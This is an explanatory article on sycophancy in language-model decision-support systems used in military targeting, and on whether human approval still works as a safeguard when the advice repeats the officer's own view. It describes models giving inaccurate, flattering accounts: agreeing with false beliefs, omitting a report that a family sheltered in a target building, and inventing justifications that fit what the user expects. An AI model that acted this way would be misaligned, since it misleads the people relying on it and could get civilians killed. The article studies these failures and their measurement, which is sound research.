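# Human control over military AI that agrees with its operator

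## Human approval, advisory systems and the question

Human control over military AI is the principle that people, not machines, decide when to use force. The usual way to apply it is to require a person to approve an action before anyone carries it out, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. The principle developed around weapons that might fire by themselves, but much of the AI that armed forces now use instead sorts intelligence, summarises reports and suggests targets or plans, and an officer then decides. Such software is usually called a decision-support system, and some of it now runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

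Language models tend to agree with the people who consult them, so an officer who asks one for advice may get the view they already held. This raises the question of whether human approval still works as a safeguard when the advice repeats the approver's opinion.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes three positions a person can have relative to it. A person in the loop has to authorise the release of force, either by considering a specific target before the attack or by choosing from a list. A person on the loop supervises a system that detects targets and fires on them, and may have only limited time to veto. When people are out of the loop, the system finds, tracks and attacks targets with no human involvement or oversight.

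A system with a human in the loop attacks only if the person approves, whereas one with a human on the loop attacks unless the person stops it. Requiring approval therefore looks like the strongest guarantee of human control short of not using the machine.

However, the vocabulary describes only when a person acts, not what that person knows at the time. Bode also objects that thinking in terms of loops draws attention to the end of a decision and away from earlier stages such as data preparation. Many states and scholars prefer the term "meaningful human control", a proposed standard under which human involvement must be substantive and not merely formal, though they disagree about its exact content.

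### From intelligence to strike

Approval is one moment in a long staff process, which military doctrines divide up in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into four phases: setting objectives, developing targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. A more concrete sequence appears in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), an article on the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It follows an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

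1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario.
2. An intelligence directorate uses satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, together with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the munitions available.
4. A lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes.
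5. The planning staff convert the database into a war plan.
6. The operations staff use the plan to produce air tasking orders for the units that will carry it out.

US policy requires that humans select all targets, according to Defense One. People give approval at several points in the process. In step 2 an analyst may accept or reject a label that software has put on an image, and staff verify a target before they give it a priority. The commander's approval carries the most legal weight. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Dorsey (2025) explains in *Proportionality under Pressure* that commanders must assess the potential for civilian harm before they approve a strike and take all feasible precautions to reduce it. They therefore have to give their approval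 after steps 2 to 4, which supply the material for that assessment, and before step 6, which turns the plan into orders.

Much of what a commander knows about a target comes through other people, and a growing share comes through software.

### A weapon, a classifier and a language model

Three quite different machines go by the name of military AI.

The first is the weapon that selects its own targets. Dorsey quotes a November 2024 draft definition from the UN talks, under which a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks". Such a weapon operates only while a mission is being carried out. It need not contain AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note that some people count landmines as LAWS. A more modern candidate is the loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area until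 a target appears. Operators usually approve its attacks, though Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some that use force without approval in the last stage of flight. If a weapon of this type misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, it can attack the bus immediately.

A classifier labels sensor data. For example, it marks an object in a frame of drone video and assigns it a category such as "vehicle". The label may often be wrong, but it depends on the image, and the analyst's opinion of what the image shows is not an input.

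A language model can summarise a stack of reports, answer a question about them and propose what to do next. Blanchard and Bruun sort the work of decision-support systems into describing, predicting and recommending, and a language model can do all three in a single reply. Its input includes the wording of the question, so if an officer's question reveals what the officer thinks, the model receives that opinion along with the evidence. This is why agreement with the operator is a problem for language models in a way that it is not for an image classifier.

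A classifier or language model can hurt someone only if a person acts on its output, so Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from decision-support systems indirect. The systems' recommendations influence a decision that formally remains with a human. Dorsey describes how this advisory role has made them seem less troubling than autonomous weapons. Many people presume that human oversight will correct the software's errors.

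### Language models in military use

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both classifiers and language models in the system. The classifiers find potential targets in live video and put a yellow box around them, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. The language models are in a separate layer. CSIS reviewed Palantir documents that list a tool for analysing files that users upload and another that gives interactive assistants access to an organisation's own information. A former chief technology officer of Maven said the models help analysts interpret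 an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

Maven's use expanded quickly during the war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

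Sources disagree about how much of this the language model did. The Decoder, relaying the Washington Post, reported that a system with Anthropic's model Claude embedded in it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, likewise writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. Defense One, however, reported that Claude did not directly recommend targets and served as a sophisticated interface that helped coordinate Maven's other components. Part of the conflict arises because the first two accounts describe the whole platform, while Defense One describes a single component. The public evidence does not settle the rest, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence institute, adds that the degree of human oversight in the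 campaign remains unclear. Even on Defense One's narrower account, military staff were working through a language model inside a targeting platform.

That model is no longer Claude. Anthropic had insisted on limits on using its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected those limits. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. He said Maven's users had by then seen newer versions of ChatGPT and had found xAI's Grok faster. The question of agreement with the operator therefore does not depend on one company's product.

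A second deployment, GenAI.mil, reaches far more people. It is a Pentagon portal to commercial language models for unclassified work, and it opened with Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed uses for such tools ranging from drafting letters to analysing drone footage (Small Wars Journal, *GenAI.mil*, 2026). The portal had 1.5 million users within six months (Nichols, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, 2026), and Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). One official with access to the portal told DefenseScoop, Vincent's outlet, that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Most of this is office work, but military offices produce the briefings and assessments that commanders read.

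Other countries are following. According to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), the Dutch army was developing DefGPT, its own counterpart to ChatGPT, to help its operators in wartime.

### The officer and the building

The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, mentioned DefGPT in a summary of work by one of its researchers, Jonathan Kwik. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines what computer scientists call sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to align their outputs with a user's views or preferences even when the user is wrong. The institute's summary gives his example of an AI system that might tell an officer a military objective is clear of civilians, when the correct but unwelcome answer is that a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

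In a more detailed version of the case, an officer believes that a building is clear of civilians and asks an assistant to confirm it. The assistant has access to a recent report that a family has moved in, but it replies that the building is clear, and the officer approves the strike.

The officer in Kwik's example was not careless, at least by ordinary standards, because he or she asked before approving. A human was in the loop throughout. The necessary information was in the files, but it did not reach the officer. The worst known error of the Iran war, the strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed more than 170 people, was different. Klare reports that a preliminary military assessment found that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part, but even a perfectly candid assistant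 working only from those maps would have repeated the mistake.

Suppose the same officer had instead suspected that people were living in the building and asked the assistant to confirm it. With the same report in the files, the assistant would have answered that the building was occupied. Output that follows the operator's view instead of the evidence is called mirroring, whatever the cause. One cause is sycophancy, which comes from training. Advice has independence if, given the same evidence, it would have been the same had the operator believed the opposite. The assistant's advice lacks independence even when it is correct.

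The example is hypothetical, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways list a similar possible failure in *AI Decision Support Systems*. A system could play down estimates of civilian harm when accurate ones would complicate the mission. Their evidence for the failures they list comes from experiments with advanced models, not from military operations.

### The argument, and the intuition against it

The worry that the example raises can be put as an argument with four premises.

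1. Human approval is a safeguard only if it can catch errors.
2. To catch an error, the approver needs information beyond his or her existing belief.
3. The approver relies on the machine to supply that information.
4. A mirroring machine does not supply it.

If all four hold, approval is no safeguard when the machine repeats the approver's view. The officer's signature would record a belief they held before consulting anything, and the strike would go ahead as it would have without the assistant, except that the file would show that a check had been made.

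Many people, and perhaps soldiers especially, will feel that this is backwards. To them, controlling a machine means having it do what they want. They fear machines with aims of their own, and a machine that follows its operator in everything would seem to be under perfect control. Bode finds a similar view in American and British military thinking, which treats AI technologies as essentially tools, with humans above them in a hierarchy. Nichols rejects the word "tool" but keeps the hierarchy, arguing that AI agents should be subordinates that act within a commander's intent, while the commander owns every risk.

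The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed the same instinct publicly. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth ruled out using any model that "won't allow you to fight wars", as quoted in Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael told a podcast he was alarmed that a guardrail or refusal might cut in during the next operation and leave American personnel at risk. He also worried about models that "do not follow instructions", according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*.

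Hegseth and Michael were talking about machines that refuse, and neither was defending one that agrees with a false belief, but their reasoning easily extends to it. If the danger is a machine that departs from its operator's will, the safest machine is one that never does. In the example, the officer judged the building to be clear and decided to strike it, and the assistant did not interfere with that decision. The officer remains responsible under the chain of command, and on this view nobody has lost control.

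## How an AI system comes to mirror its operator

The assistant's false answer about the building may have come from sycophancy, a model's trained tendency to favour its user's views or wishes over accuracy. Several other faults could have produced the same answer, and they would require different responses.

### What counts as sycophancy

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions for calling an answer sycophantic. The user has to give a cue, such as a stated belief or a leading question. The model's answer has to move towards that cue, and it has to become worse as a result, for instance by leaving out a relevant fact or failing to correct a mistake. The officer's request to confirm that the building is clear is a cue, the reassuring answer moves towards it, and the answer is worse because it omits the report. A polite answer that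 mentions the family would not count as sycophantic, nor would one that changes because the officer has supplied new evidence.

Obedience, which means doing what the user orders, is different from sycophancy, which affects what a system reports as true. Anthropic (2026), in its research on AI agents, calls obedience to a harmful order "harmful compliance." An assistant could report that a family is in the building and still draft the strike order when told to, much as a staff officer might deliver bad news and then carry out the decision. The Pentagon's complaint about models that refuse or ignore instructions is about obedience.

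Language models also hallucinate, meaning they confidently state invented information. A hallucinating assistant might report the building clear even to an officer who suspected that people were inside. Hallucination can also combine with the tendency to agree with the user. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief for commanders from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that models make up justifications for their recommendations. These justifications tend to fit what the user expects and may have little to do with how the model produced its output.

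Sycophancy is harder to separate from adaptation to a commander's intent, because military staffs are supposed to fit their work to what the commander wants. From the Green Notebook's *My Commander Is Available 24/7* describes how the US Army's 2d Cavalry Regiment built D6.1, an AI persona that imitates the expectations, decision-making style and command philosophy of its commander, Colonel Neal, so that his staff can consult it when he is not there. His views should shape the answer when a staff officer asks which of two routes the colonel would prefer, but not when the officer asks whether a bridge on one route will bear a tank. A commander's goals and tolerance for risk may legitimately change a recommendation, but they should not change an estimate of the facts. One sentence often mixes the two. For example, "the building is clear" may mean that nobody is inside, or that the chance of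 anyone being inside is low enough to accept.

Often the operator is right, and a good assistant will agree. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, call agreement genuine if the user's claim is true and sycophantic if it is false. They count only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion, so as not to mistake ignorance for sycophancy. This definition works well for arithmetic but is too loose for an officer's assistant, because an assistant that agreed with everything would be credited with genuine agreement whenever the officer was right. To find out whether it would have agreed with the officer either way, someone has to ask the same question again while stating the opposite opinion.

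### How ratings reward agreement

The standard explanation for sycophancy is that people rate models' answers during training and prefer ones that agree with them. This training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. A company trains a model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
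3. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.
4. The company adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

None of these steps directly checks whether an answer is true. Truth affects training only through the raters, who can reward a true answer when they recognise it as true.

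Training can favour agreement over accuracy when raters often cannot check the answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that an answer earns two points if the rater can see that it is accurate and one point if it agrees with what the rater already thought. If raters can always check, an accurate answer that contradicts them earns two points and a false one that agrees with them earns one, so training favours accuracy. If they can check only one answer in three, the accurate answer earns two-thirds of a point on average while the false one still earns one, so training favours agreement. Raters could not check much of what a commander wants to know, such as what an enemy intends.

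The ratings themselves provide evidence for this account. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that collections of human preferences contain biases that teach models to agree with users. Some companies skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but this would also pass on any bias in them. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of its model GPT-4o that critics had condemned for uncritically mirroring its users' sentiments.

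### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a recommendation changes when only the operator's stated view changes. Suppose testers give an assistant files on ten buildings. They submit each file twice, changing only a note on what the officer believes: in one version that the building is clear, in the other that it is occupied.

| Number of buildings | Answer when the officer believes "clear" | Answer when the officer believes "occupied" | Changed? |
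|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clear | Clear | No |
| 3 | Occupied | Occupied | No |
| 4 | Clear | Occupied | Yes |

The answer changes for four buildings out of ten, so the flip rate is 40%. For the other six, the advice does not depend on this opinion, though it may depend on others.

The testers could measure the flip rate without knowing which buildings were occupied, which is an advantage in war, where the truth may come out late or never. But the flip rate does not measure accuracy. An assistant that answered "clear" every time would have a flip rate of zero, even if some buildings were occupied. To estimate the harm, the testers would need to know which buildings were occupied. If two of the four buildings for which the assistant's answer changed were occupied, an officer who believed that all ten were clear would get a false confirmation on those two.

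The testers would also need to allow for chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the answers change in 5% of cases when the testers repeat a prompt word for word, about 5 of the 40 points may be due to chance rather than to the officer.

Many studies use a related method, in which the user objects after the model has answered and researchers count how often the answer changes. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro this way on mathematical and medical questions. They found what they call sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases, but about three-quarters of these changes were improvements. The models moved to a correct answer in 43.52% of cases and to an incorrect one in 14.66%.

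The 58% is not an error rate, because it includes cases where the model corrected a wrong answer. But those improvements are less reassuring for an officer than for a student checking homework, because they depended on the user being right to object. Officers don't need the correction when they are already right, but they do need the model to hold its position when they are wrong.

### Measurements on models

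Wang and colleagues asked seven openly available models multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. Each model had about 7 billion parameters and was released between 2022 and 2024. One version of the prompt contained only the question, while in another the user first stated a belief in one of the three wrong answers, which the researchers picked at random. When the user stated a belief, the models chose that wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

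The researchers next varied the user's claimed expertise from beginner to intermediate to expert, such as a professor of computer science. This changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4% for any model. Grammatical person had more effect. The models agreed more often when the expert spoke in the first person ("I believe") than when the prompt attributed the same belief to someone else ("they believe"), and the average difference across levels of expertise was 13.6%.

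To see where the agreement arose, Wang and colleagues looked inside two of the models. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and researchers can check after each layer which answer the model would give if processing stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, neither the right answer nor the user's wrong one had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if the user had given one. When the prompt included an opinion, the right answer never built up a strong lead, so the model did not first settle on the right answer and then change it to match the user's.

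The team then copied the model's internal state at a late layer from a run without a user opinion in the prompt into a run with one. Agreement with the user fell by 36%. Copying in the other direction raised agreement with the wrong answer to 47%, even though the prompt contained no opinion. This is good evidence that the internal shift causes the agreement.

The 63.7% figure is not a reliable estimate for the models that armed forces use, because the seven models tested were small and may not have known many of the answers in the first place. Three of them (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) had learned only to predict text, with no training on human ratings. They still followed the user at least 46.6% of the time, perhaps because a text that contains "I believe the right answer is B" often continues with B. Training on human ratings is therefore not the only source of mirroring, and better ratings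 might not remove all of it.

The study by Vennemeyer and colleagues suggests that sycophantic agreement and praise are separate behaviours inside a model, so there is no single fault to remove. They tested arithmetic problems and simple facts, mainly on Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. For each behaviour, they calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between answers with and without it, and called this difference the behaviour's direction. A similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praising the user had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout.

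They then added or subtracted these directions while the model was running. Each intervention mostly affected only the behaviour it targeted, and the result held in two other models. So a developer who stops a model from flattering people may not have stopped it from agreeing with them. An assistant with a curt military manner could still agree with its operator that an occupied building is clear, and its manner might make the answer more convincing.

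A model that keeps a correct answer when a user disputes it may still abandon that answer to match what it has been told about the user's preferences. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested AI agents on financial tasks. When the user rebutted or contradicted the correct answer, performance dropped only slightly or moderately, less than earlier research would suggest. When the prompt instead contained information about the user's preferences that conflicted with the correct answer, most of the models failed. One possible reason is that researchers have tested open contradiction the most, and developers have trained models not to give in to it.

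Models also differ in how readily they agree with their operators. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 30 business scenarios. When managers' directives rested on flawed assumptions, some models challenged the assumptions and others tended to comply. Maven's users may therefore get their own views back more or less often since the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models.

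Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, doubt that sycophancy studies all measure the same thing. They identify five methods in the literature, including giving the model an invented user profile and asking it "Are you sure?", and point out that what looks like sycophancy in a profile test can be ordinary personalisation. None of the studies they reviewed tested whether people perceive the models as sycophantic. They suggest a more neutral term, such as "response alignment", when researchers have not tested people's perceptions.

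That last objection is weak here. For an officer's approval to catch errors, it matters whether the system's answer changed with the officer's opinion, not whether the officer felt flattered. The objection about methods is more serious. Wang and colleagues' 63.7%, Fanous and colleagues' 58.19% and the modest drops in finance come from different tests, so comparing them does not show that models have improved.

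### How an operator's view gets into a military system

In most experiments, the AI system gets the user's opinion from a sentence or two in the prompt. A military system can get an officer's opinion in other ways, and the officer may not be aware of all of them. Four of these ways exist only in systems that process language.

**The wording of the question.** An operator who writes "Confirm that the building is clear" instead of "Is anyone in the building?" reveals their own view. Wording can also affect what the model reads. Batzner and colleagues cite research in which search systems favoured material that matched the perspective of the query. If the assistant searches the files for signs that the building is clear, it may never find the report about the family.

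A user's account or signature can show their rank, such as colonel, and the software may pass this to the model with the question.

A chatbot's input normally includes the earlier part of the conversation. If an officer voices a suspicion and asks a carefully neutral question two hours later, the suspicion is still in that input. Fanous and colleagues found that sycophantic behaviour, once it appeared, persisted in 78.5% of cases.

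**Retrieved documents.** Some assistants in Maven can draw on an organisation's own files, which may include draft plans, commander's guidance and earlier assessments. Suppose a draft plan lists the building as clear because the officer said so last week. The assistant can now cite the plan, which makes the officer's own belief look like a second source. This can happen even if the officer asks a neutral question in a new conversation. Most of the finance models failed in a similar condition, where the information supplied included the user's preferences.

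None of this affects an image classifier, because its input includes no question or conversation history. Both classifiers and language models can come to mirror their operator in two slower ways.

**User feedback.** If a developer retrains a language model on officers' ratings of its answers, the officers become the raters in step 2 above, with the same preference for agreement. Classifiers can also learn from their users. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, notes that people can in principle check whether a classifier has identified an enemy vehicle correctly, and retrain the model if it is faulty. Retraining improves the model if they check its label against what the vehicle turned out to be. But if analysts who expect troop carriers keep rejecting the label "bus", and nobody checks, retraining will teach the classifier to match their expectation.

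**Thresholds and target profiles.** Before a mission, people decide what a system should look for and how confident it must be before it raises an alert. Suppose a classifier gives an object a score of 0.65 for "troop carrier". A box appears on the screen if the threshold is 0.6, but not if it is 0.8. A commander who is convinced that the area is full of enemy vehicles may prefer the lower threshold. More boxes then appear, which seem to confirm the commander's belief. A language model that ranks targets by criteria written in advance has the same weakness. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes the wider pattern, in which AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach commanders before they have weighed any alternatives.

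Thresholds and profiles produce mirroring without sycophancy, because nobody has trained the machine to please anyone. The flip rate, as testers would normally measure it, does not detect this mirroring. If an analyst changes opinion while looking at the screen, the classifier's label stays the same and the flip rate is zero. But a commander with the opposite belief would have chosen a different threshold, and the screen would have looked different from the start, so a fair test has to change the settings along with the opinion.

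Mirroring should still be easier to discover in a classifier than in a language model. If a classifier labels a vehicle a bus, someone can eventually find out whether it is one. There is no such check on a language model's assessment of what an adversary intends, or on the course of action it recommends.

### Does rank make it worse?

It seems plausible that the more experience and conviction a commander expresses, the more likely a model is to "cave to the user's expectations", but the source of this claim is unclear. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), a set of research notes published online, credits it in one place to a CSET report, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, and in another credits the identical sentence to a study in the journal Science, by way of a television station's website. The report's executive summary on CSET's website is about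 how AI failures could escalate a crisis. It does not mention the authority of users, and neither does CSET's one-page summary. The sentence may come from somewhere else, so it is not safe to cite it as a CSET finding.

In contrast, an experiment by Wang and colleagues found that users' claims of expertise made almost no difference to how often the models agreed with them. The models' internal states were also nearly the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. The researchers conclude that the models did not register expertise as a meaningful factor.

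This does not settle the matter for armed forces. A colonel's authority to give orders is different from a professor's expertise, and a larger model instructed to support a commander might treat rank differently. The claim is also about conviction, which Wang and colleagues did not vary. Fanous and colleagues found that models switched to wrong answers most often when objections were backed by citations, so how well supported a claim looks may matter more than who makes it. A direct test would give a current model the same files and opinion each time and change only the rank of the person asking.

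Even if rank has no effect on a model's answers, a commander's views could still influence them more than a lieutenant's, because staff write the commander's views into more documents. An assistant that draws on guidance, plans and briefings will retrieve those views repeatedly. But if a stated opinion is enough to sway a model, an analyst can get a mirrored answer as easily as a general can. The analyst's report then goes up the chain of command, and the commander has no way to tell that the machine's assessment began as the analyst's guess.

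### Fielded systems

No known public study has measured sycophancy or flip rates in a fielded military system. Kwik, of the Asser Institute, offers a theoretical account of the risk, and the Chinese military's newspaper has warned about it, as Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, but neither is a test. Probasco and colleagues, who surveyed the decision-support systems on the market, say they lack exact information about how each one works internally.

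Results on commercial models are still relevant because US forces have used one in war, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) note in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. But a fielded system has its own instructions, documents and perhaps further training, any of which could raise or lower the flip rate.

AI companies may not be able to test how their tools affect military users. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company was most worried that it had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. It also had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools, and its officials learned only afterwards that the tools had helped to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026. The Pentagon has the access needed for such a test, but Defense One found scant evidence that it was monitoring the effects of AI on its users. A former senior military official who had worked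 on deploying AI in combat suggested that this might be because of the pace and urgency of deployment.

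## Does human approval assume an independent machine?

Even without measurements from fielded systems, we can work out how mirroring would affect human approval. The effect depends on what the approval is for, because "human in the loop" covers two different safeguards.

### Two safeguards under one name

One safeguard is to have a human check the machine's output. For example, if a classifier labels a bus as a troop carrier, an analyst can look at the video and reject the label. This works only if the analyst judges the video independently of the label.

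The machine can also give the human evidence. For example, an officer believes a building is clear, the machine finds a report about a family there, and the officer calls off the strike. This works only if the machine's output doesn't depend on what the officer believes.

Official defences of human approval mostly treat it as a human check on the machine. War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, as saying, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." The journal's explanation for keeping a human in the loop begins with people's valuable decision-making capabilities. Critics tend to treat approval the same way. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, mainly because of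 automation bias, a person's tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. An analyst with that tendency stops judging the video independently, and the human check fails.

An assistant that mirrors its operator adds no independent evidence. An officer using one may have formed a careful judgement of their own, and could still reject an answer that seemed wrong. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines meaningful human involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs, and this officer still has all of those abilities. But the assistant's answers repeat the officer's own judgement, so they give the officer nothing to challenge. They also repeat the officer's mistakes, which the officer is badly placed to notice when approving them.

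How much an assistant's tendency to agree with its operator matters depends on who first proposed the target. If software proposes a target that nobody had considered, it has no opinion to mirror, and catching a mistake depends mainly on the human check. If the officer proposes the target and asks the assistant about it, catching a mistake depends mainly on the assistant's evidence, which may mirror the officer's opinion.

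### Authority without knowledge

The argument against mirrored approval assumes that approval is a safeguard only if it can catch errors. Some writers on military command would reject this because they think control is a matter of authority rather than knowledge. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that command can secure responsibility and accountability for a technology without constant direct control over it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a separate paper on military robots, would replace the language of control altogether with that of command, and holds that a chain of responsibility is always present. On this view, the officer who approves a strike on an occupied building has still exercised control, though badly.

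Nuclear weapons are the best example for this side. US Department of Defense Instruction 3150.02 describes the President as the "sole authority" for using them. Nobody else has to agree that the President is right. The two-person rules apply further down the chain of command. When a Minuteman missile crew receives a launch order, both officers compare its code with one from a sealed envelope, then turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. The officers confirm that the order is genuine but not that it is wise. In 1975 the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who had asked what checks existed to stop unauthorised launch orders.

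Two-person rules show why a second person's approval is not enough. U.S. Air Force Instruction 91-104 requires each member of a two-person team to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A crew member who turned the key whenever the other did would meet the requirement for two people but add no protection.

The President's sole authority settles who decides, and no one presents it as protection against the President's mistakes. Governments, by contrast, offer human approval as an answer to the fear that AI will help to kill the wrong people, and for that purpose it has to catch errors. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that people can exert control over AI in various ways and that policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. An approval that only establishes who must answer for a strike may be useful to a later court-martial, but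 it doesn't protect the people whom the strike would wrongly kill.

People need some knowledge of the situation even to be responsible for a decision. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) proposes that humans make all the moral decisions and machines make none. The quality of the machine's judgement still matters under this proposal. The paper warns against giving people an impossible moral task, because they then become scapegoats for faults in the system's design. An officer who asked whether anyone was in the building and received a false assurance is close to that position. The paper also rules out autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and an assistant that omits the report about the family influences the outcome.

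A similar objection is that soldiers control rifles perfectly well, though rifles have no judgement. Kahn makes the related point that armed forces have never made human control a standard condition for delegating to tools. Her example is the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter. Pilots remain responsible throughout a catapult launch from a carrier, but they keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they could.

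These machines carry out actions, though, and a soldier doesn't use a rifle to find out whether someone is a combatant. The soldier learns that by looking, from other soldiers, or perhaps through a night sight. A night sight that showed whatever the soldier expected to see would be dangerous, even if the rifle fired exactly as intended. Similarly, the F/A-18's computer is worth trusting at launch because the angle it sets does not depend on what the pilot feels is right.

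### Catching an error by thinking again

The argument's next premise, that an approver can catch an error only with information beyond his or her existing belief, is false as a general claim, because people often find their own mistakes when they have to stop and sign something. An officer about to sign might remember that the supposedly empty building is next to a clinic and that patients' relatives sleep nearby. Annett and Giordano argue that friction in military decisions has traditionally forced people to pause and reflect, and that AI reduces this friction. If so, approval is valuable partly because it delays the decision.

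The premise does hold for facts the officer has never encountered. For example, the officer cannot work out by reflection that the family moved in yesterday. Many of the most important targeting errors involve such facts, because people move and buildings change use.

An assistant that agrees with its operator may also discourage second thoughts. An officer who consults it because of a slight doubt gets a confirmation when pursuing the doubt might have been useful. The confirmation gives the officer a reason to stop thinking, though experiments are needed to establish whether people actually do.

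### Lawyers, analysts and shared models

An officer on a planning staff normally has sources of information besides the machine, contrary to the third premise. Analysts verify the target and a lawyer reviews it. If the lawyer calls an observation post and learns about the family, the assistant's false answer does little harm. Some approvals are therefore safe even when the machine mirrors its operator, provided that someone on the staff can get the facts another way.

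In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's blind follower always agrees, so the follower's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who agrees 80% or even 40% of the time, if the rate is the same whether the first person is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

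He describes two ways to pass the test. A second person can reach the conclusion separately, as a second eyewitness does, or start from the first person's reasons and look hard for anything that would defeat them. A military lawyer who has read the commander's plan can therefore still be a real check on it, as long as the lawyer would have objected if the plan had been wrong.

Human staffs sometimes fail this test as well. In 2015, intelligence analysts at US Central Command complained that senior leaders were altering reports on the Islamic State to make them more optimistic. A congressional report in 2016 found that the analysis those leaders approved was consistently more positive than analysis from elsewhere in the intelligence community, though the Pentagon's inspector general cleared the leaders the following year. Wavell Room (2025), a British military website, points out that an AI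 system has "no fear of its Commander, and no career aspirations", but a model can repeat the commander's view without either motive.

Independent judgment is harder to get when the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all use the same model. If each member of staff puts their own view to the model, its mirroring may do less damage than expected. The model agrees with both a doubtful lawyer and a confident analyst, so their disagreement survives and the commander may hear of it. The worst case is a draft plan that already contains the commander's view, because everyone's assistant may retrieve that plan.

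Intelligence services call this problem circular reporting. A single source reaches an analyst through several channels and looks like several sources. The CIA retracted more than 100 reports based on the claims of one informant, codenamed Curveball. It could retract them only because it knew which reports came from him. If a model restates the commander's guess in a legal memo and the lawyer signs it, the memo may contain nothing to show where the guess came from.

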